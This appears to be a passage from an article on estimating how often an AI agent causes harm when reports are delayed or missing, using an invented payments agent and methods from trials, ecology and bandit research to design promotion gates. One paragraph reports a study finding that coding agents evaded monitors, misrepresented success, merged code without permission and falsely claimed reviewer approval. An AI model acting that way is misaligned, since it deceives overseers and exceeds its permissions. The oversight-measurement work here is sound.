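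In Chapelle's formulas, 1 − exp(−λe) is close to λe when the elapsed time *e* is short compared with the usual delay. The chance that a report has arrived is then about p × λ × e, so we can estimate the product of *p* and λ from the data, but not either one alone. Doubling the harm rate *p* and halving the reporting rate λ would leave the data almost unchanged.

*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case. If an option always produces the event but only after an infinite delay, its record is identical to that of an option that never produces the event. No statistical method can tell the two apart without outside information about delays.

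A cure model formally requires follow-up to last longer than the longest delay. Exponential delays have no maximum, so analysts need a practical threshold. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe one rule based on two shares at the end of follow-up. The first is the share still waiting among cases that will eventually have the event, and the second is the share of all cases that have had no event by then. The rule requires the ratio of the first to the second to be below 5%. The ratio was 0.6% in the leukaemia trial. For the payments agent, it is 37% at week four and would fall to 5% at week 12.

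The 12-week figure depends on already knowing that the mean delay is four weeks. For the second agent, the same rule would require 78 weeks. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* notes that the usual tests for sufficient follow-up don't show how much more is needed. A company can calculate this from its fitted curve, but a curve fitted to four weeks of data may be badly wrong about week 40.

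A company also cannot assume that early estimates always err in the same direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each examined at two follow-up times. Early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

The most practical remedy is to estimate the delay curve from other data. The payments company could use its years of records on human staff to see how long customers took to complain about their errors. With λ fixed, the company needs to estimate only *p*, and even a short record is informative. The estimate will be misleading, though, if customers take longer to notice the agent's errors than they took to notice the staff's.

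### When a new version or task changes the delay

Delays can differ between otherwise similar cases. *Personalized Interpolation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports that delays vary substantially between advertisers and products. For example, the time from installing a game to reaching a particular event in it depends on the type of game and its audience. An agent's tasks probably vary at least as much. A duplicate payment appears on the next bank statement, but a payment recorded in the wrong tax year may not surface until an audit.

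Manegueu and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm wrongly assumes that all options share one delay curve. In their simulation, algorithms repeatedly chose between two options with success rates of 60% and 80%. The better option had much longer delays. After 100 rounds, about 25% of its results were still outstanding, compared with 1% for the other. An algorithm that assumed a single delay curve settled on the worse option, and its losses kept growing. The researchers' algorithm, which assumed only an upper bound on how many results could arrive late, found the better one.

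However, Manegueu and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed to do as well as possible under a pessimistic bound on delays can't also do as well as possible when the delays turn out to be shorter. A company that allows for very slow reports will likewise be too cautious about an agent whose harms surface quickly.

In the simulation, the late results were successes, so the slow option looked worse than it was. When the late results are reports of harm, the agent looks safer than it is. Suppose the payments company installs a new version of its agent and also gives it quarterly bills, so the mean delay rises from four weeks to 12. If the harm rate stays the same, about 0.9 reports will arrive in the first four weeks. The company, still using the old curve, divides by 0.368 and predicts 2.4 reports in total instead of 6. Even if the new version caused twice as much harm, the company would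 predict only 4.9 and conclude that the agent had improved.

A real improvement can also increase the average reporting delay. If a new model stops paying bills twice but still misreads some suppliers' details, the errors that customers notice quickly will disappear and those they notice later will remain. Estimates based on the old delay curve will exaggerate the improvement, because a smaller share of reports will have arrived than the curve predicts.

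An organisation can reduce this problem by keeping a separate delay curve for each kind of task and rechecking it after every change of model. At first, it will have too few reports to do this for a new version, so it should calculate the harm rate under several plausible curves. With two reports at week four, the payments company would estimate that customers will eventually report 0.14% of payments if the mean delay is four weeks, 0.33% if it is 12, and 0.68% if it is 26. Only the first estimate is below the limit, and the four-week record does not show which delay is right.

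## How can harms that nobody reported be counted?

Customers will eventually make 6 reports about the payments agent's first 4,000 payments. The agent could have caused 6 harms, all of which customers reported, or 100 harms, of which they reported 6%. The harm rate would be 0.15% in the first case, which is within the 0.2% limit, and 2.5% in the second, which is more than twelve times the limit.

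Statisticians call this an identification problem. Reports reveal only the product of the harm rate and the reporting probability, and more reports don't separate the two. After a million payments, the company would know the product very precisely and still know neither factor. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove a version of this for residents' complaints to a city. If incidents occur at rate Λ, and residents report each open incident at rate λ, the city learns of separate incidents at this rate:

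**rate of reported incidents = Λ × [1 − average of e^(−λT)]**

*T* is the time an incident stays open, and the part in brackets is *r*, the chance that somebody reports the incident before it ends. A neighbourhood with few complaints about fallen trees may have few fallen trees or few people who report them.

The company needs information beyond the number of reports to separate the two factors. Each way of getting it depends on an assumption the company must justify.

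### Checking actions at random

The most direct way to count unreported harms is a random audit. Suppose the payments agent has been running for several months, and the company picks 2,000 payments at random from those old enough for any report to have arrived. Auditors find 10 harmful payments, and customers had reported 3 of them.

**estimated r = audited harms that someone had reported ÷ all audited harms = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%**

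Dividing the 6 reports about the first 4,000 payments by 0.3 gives 20 harms, or 0.5%, which is the true rate.

But 10 harms is a very small sample. With 3 of the 10 reported, the 95% confidence interval for *r* is about 7% to 65%, so the 6 reports could represent anywhere from 9 to 90 harms. That range would be wider if it included chance variation in the number of reports. To estimate *r* to within 10 percentage points, the company would need about 80 harms, which would mean auditing about 16,000 payments.

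The audit also gives an estimate that doesn't use *r*. Ten harms in 2,000 payments is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.24% to 0.92%, or 10 to 37 harms per 4,000 payments. This range is much narrower than 9 to 90, and all of it is above the company's limit, so the audit alone is enough to fail the agent. The estimate of *r* is more useful for later periods, when the company may audit less, if customers' reporting habits haven't changed.

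Reviewers can count unreported harms by searching records for them, as they have done on a large scale in hospitals. Nurses screened 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and physicians then found 498 adverse events in the flagged records. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) looked for the same events in the hospitals' incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. They found 18, or 3.6%. They had to exclude 1,236 of the hospitals' 10,668 reports, some because they were anonymous. If the excluded reports had matched as often as the rest, the share would still have been only about 4%.

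An audit can also run continuously with little work. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers checked 20 randomly selected records every month for four years, or 960 in all. A sample this small works well in hospitals, where adverse events are common, but at the payments agent's harm rate, 960 payments would contain only about five harms.

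### Checking risky actions more often

When harm is rare, auditors can find more of it by checking risky actions more heavily, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose 10% of the agent's payments go to new suppliers. The company audits 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the others, and finds 30 harmful payments in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw rate is 1.6%, which is far too high. An ordinary payment had only a ninth of the chance of being picked, so it should count nine times:

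**(30 × 1 + 2 × 9) ÷ (1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 9) = 48 ÷ 10,000 = 0.48%**

The company now has 32 harms instead of 10 to compare with its complaints. But the two ordinary harms account for 18 of the 48 units of weight, so the estimate of *r* depends heavily on whether customers reported those two. The estimate of the overall harm rate is only about a tenth more precise than with a simple random sample.

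The Dutch hospital sample had the same feature. It took 200 discharged patients and up to 200 deceased patients from each hospital, so it contained far more deaths than a simple random sample would. The 3.6% is unweighted, so it may not be the share for all patients.

Checking only the actions a company expects to go wrong would miss unexpected failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses weights like those above to test AI agents on a different mix of tasks from the one they will meet in use. Its guarantee requires an upper limit on the weights, which testers can ensure by drawing a fixed share of the tasks from the real mix. If an automated judge does most of the checking, every true failure must also have some chance of a full check. Otherwise the judge could miss one kind of failure every time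 without anyone finding out.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested ways of choosing which synthetic records to audit, including a case with a change that the visible data didn't reveal. In that case, with about 100 audits, sampling by past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time when sampling by past errors and 94% of the time when sampling uniformly. The case was deliberately severe, but an agent's errors can easily move somewhere new after a change of model.

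### Harms that auditors miss

Auditors who work from the company's logs will miss some harms, such as fraud with a genuine-looking invoice. The effect on the estimates depends on which harms they miss.

Suppose the auditors miss half of the reported harms and half of the unreported ones. In 2,000 payments they would find about 5 harms, of which 1.5 had been reported. The estimate of *r* would still be 30%, and dividing the number of reports by it would still give the right total. The direct estimate would fall to 0.25%, half the true rate. So the estimate through *r*, though much less precise, can still be right when auditors miss many harms.

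This method undercounts harms if auditors tend to miss the same ones customers do. If auditors found every reported harm but only half of the others, they would find 6.5 harms on average, 3 of them reported. The estimate of *r* would rise to 46%, and the company would calculate 13 harms in its first 4,000 payments instead of 20.

Hiding the complaints log from auditors until they have finished prevents complaints from leading them to harms they might otherwise have missed. The Dutch physicians finished their reviews before the researchers matched the reviews with reports. The physicians were still limited to what hospital staff had written down, just as a payments auditor is limited to the payment log unless they also contact the customer or the supplier.

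### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists first used it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The marked share of the second group estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

For an agent, one list could be complaints and the other could be the findings of a separate monitor. Suppose that all reports about the agent's first 8,000 payments have arrived. Complaints revealed 12 harmful payments, the monitor found 10, and 4 are on both lists, so the company knows of 18. Customers reported 4 of the monitor's 10, which suggests that *r* is about 40% and that there were about 30 harms. Chapman's estimator adjusts this calculation for small samples:

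**estimated harms = (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 27.6**

So the company should expect about 28 harms, 10 of which nobody has seen. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the estimator to check two methods of classifying markets, gives the standard formula for its variance. With *A* and *B* as the numbers on the two lists and *m* as the number on both, it is:

**variance = (A + 1)(B + 1)(A − m)(B − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]**

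For the payments, the variance is 45.8, and the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 41. The company knows of 18 harms, so the lower end is impossible, which shows how rough the formula is with such small numbers. Those 18 are already 0.225% of the 8,000 payments, so combining the lists puts the agent over the limit even without an estimate.

The true number of harms in this example is 40, so the estimate is too low. This could be chance, since independent lists would share 3 harms on average and these share 4. In practice, a low estimate often results from lists that are not independent. Customers and monitors both tend to notice a large double payment and miss a small payment to the wrong account, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the monitor triggers a refund before the customer notices the error, because few of the harms it finds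 will then lead to complaints.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to allow for dependence. They measure it by an odds ratio. Here that is the odds that the monitor finds a harm that customers report, divided by the odds that it finds one they don't report. For two lists, their definition gives:

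**unseen harms = odds ratio × (harms only in complaints × harms only in the monitor's list ÷ harms in both)**

For the payments, the part in brackets is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12.

| Odds ratio | Unseen harms | Total harms | Implied *r* for complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 24 | 50% |
| 1 (independent lists) | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| 1.83 (the true value here) | 22 | 40 | 30% |
| 3 | 36 | 54 | 22% |

All four rows fit the two lists equally well, so the company has to choose between them on other grounds. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) advises analysts to produce no estimate if they can't find an appropriate assumption. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, follows the same principle. Its compilers considered an overlap estimate but decided against one because the compilations that would have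 served as the second list were already among its sources.

A third list, such as refunds by support staff, can reveal some of the dependence between complaints and the monitor. The company can check whether the two overlap more among the harms on the refund list than they would if they were independent. It must still assume that they are related in the same way among harms that aren't on the refund list, some of which nobody has seen.

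Estimating from three lists also takes a lot of data. Sun and colleagues illustrate their notation with 100 individuals, 51 of whom are on at least one of three lists. To estimate how many are on none, the standard formula multiplies the three counts of individuals on exactly one list by the number on all three, then divides by the three counts for exactly two lists. Their figures give (13 × 14 × 13 × 1) ÷ (2 × 4 × 4), or about 74 unseen individuals, when the true number is 49. Only one individual is on all three lists, and a second would double the estimate.

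*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) says that with several lists, it can also be enough to know that a specific pair of lists is independent among otherwise similar cases. The best way to know this is to create one of the lists by random sampling. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after the other list has closed, so that being sampled can't affect who reports. The audit that found 3 reported harms out of 10 used this kind of design. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adds that even a small random sample can give much more precise estimates than the classical method. A company with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on a random audit before building a second monitor.

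### Asking the people affected

Some people who notice a harm never report it but would mention it if asked. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared unprompted reports about two eye products with what patients said in follow-up calls. On days 5, 30 and 60 of the study, callers contacted 246 patients in Peru who used glaucoma drops. They recorded 94 adverse reactions, or about 64 per 10,000 daily doses. In 13 other countries, the manufacturer received 75 unprompted reports over five and a half years, or 0.004 per 10,000 doses sold. That is about one report for every 16,600 reactions. For artificial tears, the ratio was one in 28,000.

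These ratios are too extreme to use as *r* for serious harm. All 94 reactions in the calls were mild, and 81% were eye irritation, which the product information already lists. Of the 75 unprompted reports, 18 described moderate or severe reactions, so patients and doctors were reporting selectively. The researchers also acknowledge that people may not have used every dose sold. In general, follow-up calls measure *r* well only if the people called face the same risks as everyone else and both methods count the same kinds of harm.

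Estimates of unreported harms are also imprecise when researchers extrapolate from a small follow-up sample to a large programme. *Trust but verify*, a study of male circumcision services in Zimbabwe, compared active checks with routine reports. It estimated that six sites could have missed 3,431 adverse events over three years, with a 95% interval of 1,483 to 8,070.

The payments company could call a random sample of customers and go through their latest statements with them. One call would cover all of a customer's recent payments, so this might cost less than auditing each payment. The calls would find double payments that customers had overlooked or hadn't bothered to report, but not fraudulent bills that customers still believed were real.

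### Counting repeat reports

Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves, using information that a simple count throws away. When several people report the same fallen tree, the first report shows that the incident exists. The later ones show how often people report it:

**λ = reports after the first ÷ total time between the first report and the end of observation**

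Observation ends at the city's inspection or repair, or at a fixed cut-off if that comes sooner. If reports arrive at a constant rate λ, the average delay before the first report is 1/λ.

The method could suit an agent whose errors each affect many people. Suppose the payments agent stores wrong bank details for suppliers that many customers pay, and each fault lasts ten weeks whether or not anyone reports it. Customers report 50 faults, then make 29 further reports during a total of 290 weeks of observation. The reporting rate is 0.1 per week, so the chance that nobody reports a fault in ten weeks is e^(−1), or 37%. The 50 known faults are therefore about 63% of the total, which would be 79.

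Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. In New York, they estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, they estimated 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The longer delays for root damage are plausible because hazards are easier to see. They also checked the method against storms with known dates.

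The method assumes that people report independently and at the same rate before and after the first report. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend it for public incidents, such as potholes, and not for private ones, such as bedbugs in a flat. Most of the payments agent's harms are private, because only one customer can see a double payment. The method may suit a coding agent's bugs better, and Liu and colleagues suggest applying it to software bug reports.

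The New York data also didn't fit the simple model well. The researchers had to add to the model a group of incidents, about 66% of the total, that get no further reports in the observation period regardless of the reporting rate. If many other incidents are too inconspicuous to get even a first report, the method will underestimate how many go unreported.

### Planting known faults

A company can measure how well its auditors or monitors detect harm by planting faults and counting how many they find. Suppose it adds 50 fake harmful payments to a monitor's queue, without sending any money, and the monitor catches 20 of them, or 40%. If the monitor found 8 real harms in the agent's first 4,000 payments, the estimated total for those payments is 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20.

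Planting faults makes it easy to get enough cases. With 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 26% to 55%, which gives a total of 15 to 30 harms, ignoring chance variation in the 8. But this measures the monitor's detection rate, not *r*. To measure *r* this way, the company would have to harm customers deliberately and count how many complained.

The main assumption is that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems and configurations. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so he made them subtler. The best system then caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system tested caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. If the payments monitor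 caught only 20% of real harms because they were subtler than the planted ones, its 8 findings would imply 40 harms.

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure. A payments monitor could have the same weakness, because a bill that the agent forgot to pay leaves no payment to inspect. Litvak considers dividing the number of errors found of each type by the detection rate for that type, so that each error found would count as ten if the rate were 10%. He concludes that this probably won't work yet, because it fails for types that no system can detect.

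False alarms cause the opposite error. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of AI papers to measure how many an AI checker would catch. They also had people examine the 316 potential mistakes it had flagged in published papers. A company needs both measurements:

**estimated harms = cases flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of planted faults caught**

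### What has been tried on AI incidents

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used any of these methods to estimate the share of AI agents' harms that people report. The public incident databases are poorly suited to capture–recapture. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the two best-known databases define incidents differently. The OECD's database, one of the two, groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can create a second entry. These problems make it easy to miss matches between the databases, and missed matches raise the estimate. If the payments company overlooked one of its four matches, its estimate would rise from 28 to 35.

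The databases also share a source, which would lower the estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' disclosures, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage. Nobody knows which bias would be larger. Abraham and colleagues' corrections to incident counts don't measure how many incidents nobody reported.

Researchers have made more progress with audits. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of the real coding sessions searched, and severe cases of misrepresenting success also in about 2%. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. To estimate how likely users are to report such cases, someone would have to check how many of them users had complained about.

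Li, Hays and colleagues estimate the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. They tested their method on about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which an AI model had identified the failures. On average, they needed 3,045 fully checked sessions to show that this chance was below 10%. Using an automated judge, corrected by random full checks, reduced the number of full checks to 896 but required 8,943 sessions in total. An organisation can therefore save a lot of expert time if it has plenty of sessions to examine.

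### When no estimate of *r* is credible

A company that can't estimate *r* can still set bounds on it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends Manski-type bounds for incident data. These bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Without any assumptions, they are useless for the payments agent. The first 4,000 payments led to 6 reports, and any of the other 3,994 could have been harmful, so the harm rate is between 0.15% and 100%.

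The bounds become useful once the company can defend a minimum for *r*:

**highest plausible harm rate = rate of reported harm ÷ lowest plausible r**

The minimum reporting rate could be the lower end of an audit's interval, the rate implied by the largest credible odds ratio between two lists, or the lowest rate in a comparable field. If some kinds of harm are much less likely to be reported than others, each kind needs its own minimum.

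It often helps to calculate how high *r* would have to be for the agent to pass. For the payments agent, that is 0.15% ÷ 0.2%, or 75%. The company can tell that *r* is unlikely to be that high without estimating it precisely, because the audit's whole interval, 7% to 65%, is below 75%. Of the fields with measured reporting rates, only wildlife collisions with aircraft had a rate above 75%.

This rule gives a company a reason to measure *r* more precisely. If a larger audit found 80 harms, of which customers had reported 24, the estimate of *r* would still be 30%, but the lower end of the interval would rise from 7% to 20%. The highest plausible harm rate would then fall from about 2.2% to 0.74%.

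A low minimum for *r* also increases the number of payments without a report that the company needs to show that the harm rate is low. If the company sets the bounds on *r* and on the harm rate at 97.5% confidence each, to keep 95% overall, and the minimum for *r* is about 7%, it needs nearly 28,000 fully matured payments without a report to show that the harm rate is below 0.2%. That is more than six months of work for this agent.

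An audit of 1,500 randomly chosen payments could support the same conclusion if the auditors found no harm and would have noticed any that was there. If the auditors miss some harms, but tests with planted faults show that they catch at least 80%, 1,875 payments would be enough, provided that real harms are no harder to find than the planted ones.

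## When can an agent be promoted while outcomes are still pending?

A company that waits for every outcome report before promoting an agent pays people to approve thousands of harmless actions in the meantime, but one that doesn't wait has to decide with some reports missing. Doctors face the same choice in early drug trials, where they often have to pick a dose for the next patient while earlier patients may still develop side effects. Statisticians have worked on that problem for more than 25 years, and their methods are the closest developed precedent for gating an agent's autonomy.

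### Raising doses before all the side effects appear

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a drug in people. It is meant to find the highest dose at which the chance of a severe side effect, or toxicity, stays near or below a target such as 20% or 30%. These trials usually have 10 to 50 patients (Zhou and Ji, 2020, *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*). The first patients get a low dose, and the doctors then raise, keep or lower it for the next ones. A patient corresponds to an agent's action, a dose to an autonomy level, and a late side effect to a late report.

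In the simplest trial designs, doctors wait for outcomes before raising the dose. In the common "3+3" design, three patients get the same dose, and doctors follow all three to the end of an observation window, often 28 days. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one has a severe side effect, three more get the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at that dose have one, the doctors stop raising the dose.

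With a 28-day window, working through seven doses takes at least 28 weeks. But some treatments cause harm much later. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) describes CHARIOT, a British oesophageal cancer trial with a 24-week window. With that window, seven doses would take more than three years.

New patients keep arriving while earlier results are pending. *Shift Models for Dose-Finding in Ordered Groups with Late-Onset Toxicity* (Hawila and Wages, 2025) gives an example with a 15-week observation window and one new patient a week, so up to 15 patients could arrive before the first has a final result. Doctors who wait have to turn patients away, and Zhou and Ji note that the trial may be a patient's last option. A shorter window would miss too many side effects. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding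 Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) cites data from trials of the cancer drug bortezomib in which 54% of severe side effects came after the first cycle of treatment.

### Counting part of a patient

Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM. It lets patients start treatment as they arrive and gives partial credit for those still under observation. It works as follows:

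1. The doctors choose a target risk, an observation window and a first guess at the risk of toxicity at each dose.
2. A model links dose to risk through one unknown number, β:

**risk at a dose = (first guess for that dose)^exp(β)**

3. Each patient without a toxicity gets a weight, *w*, equal to the share of the window completed. A patient with a toxicity gets full weight immediately.
4. The statistician multiplies one term for each patient to get the weighted likelihood. With *F* as the modelled risk at the patient's dose, the terms are:

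**Toxicity: F**

**No toxicity so far: 1 − w × F**

5. The statistician combines this likelihood with a prior for β, recalculates the risk at every dose, and gives the next patient the dose whose risk is closest to the target.

When β is zero, the risks equal the first guesses. A positive β means every dose is safer than first guessed. The term for a patient without a toxicity matches Chapelle's formula for a silent action, except that it uses a straight line instead of his exponential delay curve.

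Brock's *Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* gives an example with a 126-day window, a target toxicity rate of 25%, and initial estimates of 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55% for the toxicity rates of five doses. Four patients have taken the third dose and have so far gone 73, 66, 35 and 28 days without a toxicity. Their weights are 0.58, 0.52, 0.28 and 0.22, so together they count as about 1.6 fully observed patients.

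The weighted likelihood is 0.65 for a 25% risk at this dose and 0.40 for a 50% risk, so the evidence favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6. If all four patients had completed the window without a toxicity, the factor would be 5.1.

With Brock's prior (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.34), the updated average of β is about 0.49. The estimated risk is then about 10% at the third dose, 22% at the fourth and 38% at the fifth, so the next patient would get the fourth dose. Brock advises caution because nobody has taken that dose yet. Its estimated risk comes entirely from an assumed curve and four unfinished observations at a lower dose.

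Trials therefore add minimum requirements. In CHARIOT, the first three patients had to complete the whole window before the dose could rise. Such rules need precise wording. Yin and colleagues reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial in which two patients had to complete nine weeks at one dose before anyone took the next. The fifth patient took the higher dose when only one patient had completed the nine weeks. Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have added up partial follow-up until it equaled that of two patients. Teams that write a gate requiring "1,000 mature payments" should state whether 2,000 half-observed ones would also meet it.

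The time savings are large. That trial lasted 75 weeks, and Yin and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 162 with full follow-up. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations, a trial that could have taken up to 12 years took two to four, with similar accuracy and safety.

Straight-line weights assume that a toxicity is equally likely at any time in the window. Investigators can change the weights if they expect a different pattern. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a scheme for a lung cancer trial with a one-year window. It gave half the weight to the first three months and half to the other nine, because the doctors expected about as many early toxicities as late ones. Amevor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) propose estimating the weights from the delays seen during the trial. But a phase I trial often has too few toxicities for a reliable estimate, and a new agent with two reports has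 the same problem.

### Faster trials and riskier decisions

Zhou and Ji simulated several designs in 18 scenarios, with 4,000 trials of each design per scenario. Each trial had up to 36 patients and seven doses, with a 28-day window and a new patient every ten days on average. The fairest comparison is between mTPI-2, which waits for full follow-up, and TITE-TPI, which applies similar decision rules but weights pending patients. POD-TPI calculates the chance that the pending outcomes will lead to a more cautious decision, and pauses enrolment if that chance exceeds a set threshold.

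| Design | Trial length | Trials that chose the right dose | Patients given too high a dose | Decisions bolder than full follow-up would have supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mTPI-2 (waits) | 594 days | 51.9% | 22.5% | None |
| TITE-TPI | 435 days | 51.6% | 21.4% | 3.8% |
| TITE-CRM | 438 days | 55.4% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| POD-TPI, threshold 0% | 541 days | 51.0% | 21.1% | None |
| POD-TPI, threshold 10% | 475 days | 51.1% | 21.8% | 1.0% |

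Weighting patients whose outcomes were still pending made trials 27% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. But when 80% of toxicities occurred in the last quarter of the observation window, the share of overly bold decisions under TITE-TPI rose from 3.8% to 6.2%.

The simulated trials stayed accurate partly because each one waited for full follow-up before choosing its final dose. A gate has no such final step unless the company adds one. The company could treat an early promotion as provisional and confirm it only after the actions it was based on have had full follow-up.

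Fast enrolment makes the problem worse. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (2011) reports that when patients enrol quickly and toxicities appear late, TITE-CRM raises doses too aggressively and exposes many patients to toxic doses. Adding a rule that suspends enrolment made the simulated trials much safer. *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials* proposes pausing enrolment when the predicted risk to future patients is too high.

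The simplest suspension rule is a cap, such as enrolling no new patients while more than half of the outcomes at the current dose are pending. *PoD-TPI* (2019) gives an example where a 50% cap fails. A seventh patient arrives on day 63, when the estimated risk is low enough to raise the dose. The fifth and sixth patients later have severe side effects, so the seventh has taken an overly toxic dose. The cap would have allowed this because it limits how many outcomes are pending but doesn't account for how much they could change the decision.

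### What missing feedback costs a learner

Computer scientists study a related problem called the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as advertisements, and learns from the results. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

Delay alone does little harm in the long run. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) summarises results in which delay only adds a term to the bound on regret, and that term depends on the average delay. Permanently missing feedback does more harm. *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (2023) finds that it multiplies regret.

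Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, studied algorithms that discard any feedback that takes longer than a fixed window. They proved that for any such algorithm, some problem exists in which:

**regret ≥ c × the smaller of T and √(T × K ÷ τ)**

Here *T* is the number of choices, *K* is the number of options, τ is the chance that feedback arrives within the window, and *c* is a constant. If τ falls from nearly 100% to 30%, the minimum regret rises by a factor of about 1.8. The algorithm then needs about 3.3 times as many choices to return the minimum regret per choice to its earlier level. A reporting probability of 30% raises the number of actions a company needs by the same factor.

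In *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017) weight each past choice by the share of its delay that has elapsed, which is effective exposure without the factor *r*. They found that in the very long run, no algorithm can learn faster than one that ignores choices too recent to judge. But weighting recent choices led to much faster learning over a period about as long as the window, which is the period a company is in when it decides whether to promote a new agent.

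Gating is harder than these results make it look, because a bandit algorithm only has to rank its options. If people report 30% of the harms from every option, the safest option still has the fewest reports, and the algorithm can find it without knowing the reporting rate. A gate compares one agent with a fixed limit, so it needs an estimate of *r*, the share of harms that people report.

### Four rules for a gate

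A **maturity window** leaves out every action younger than a set age. If the company knows only the average delay, it can be sure that at least half of reports arrive within twice that average, as Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues point out. To be sure of 95%, it has to wait 20 times the average, which is 80 weeks for the invented payments agent. If it also knows that the delays are exponentially distributed, 12 weeks is enough.

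The window must apply to reports as well as actions. At week 16, only the agent's first 4,000 payments are at least 12 weeks old, but the company has about 18 reports about all 16,000. Dividing 18 by 4,000 would triple the apparent rate of reported harm.

**Weighted pending actions** let the company use recent payments too, but it should take the weights from the delay curve it has fitted to earlier records. At week four, weights that rise in a straight line over 12 weeks would count the first 4,000 payments as 667, while the delay curve would count them as 1,472. The company would then estimate the rate of reported harm at 0.33% instead of 0.15%. For an agent whose reports took 26 weeks on average, the same straight-line weights would be too high and make the agent look safer than it is.

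The maximum weight must also change. Doctors follow every patient in a trial, so a patient who completes the window without a severe side effect counts as one full safe outcome. A payment with no report after 12 weeks should count as at most *r* (0.3), as it does in effective exposure.

A **cap on pending actions** prevents a promotion based too heavily on recent ones. Suppose a payment counts as pending until it is 12 weeks old or someone reports it. At about 1,000 payments a week, the agent has about 12,000 pending from week 12 onward, so capping pending payments at 50% of the total delays promotion until week 24. After promotion, a cap can also limit payments made without approval. If the company allows only 3,000 of these to be pending, the agent can make about 250 a week. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the last 12 weeks would then include about 15 harmful unapproved payments, compared with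 60 without the cap.

The table compares these rules for two invented agents, the payments agent (0.5% harmful) and a safer one (0.1%). In the last four rows, the company knows *r* and the delay curve exactly and corrects for underreporting. It promotes an agent if the estimated harm rate is below 0.2%.

| Gate | Week of decision | Reports allowed | Chance of promoting the payments agent | Chance of holding back the safer agent |
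|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports ÷ all payments | 4 | 7 | 99.8% | Almost 0% |
| 12-week window, no correction for underreporting | 16 | 7 | 78% | Almost 0% |
| 12-week window | 16 | 2 | 8% | 11% |
| Weighted pending payments | 4 | 0 | 11% | 36% |
| Weighted pending payments | 16 | 7 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Weighted pending payments, 50% cap | 24 | 12 | 0.02% | 1% |

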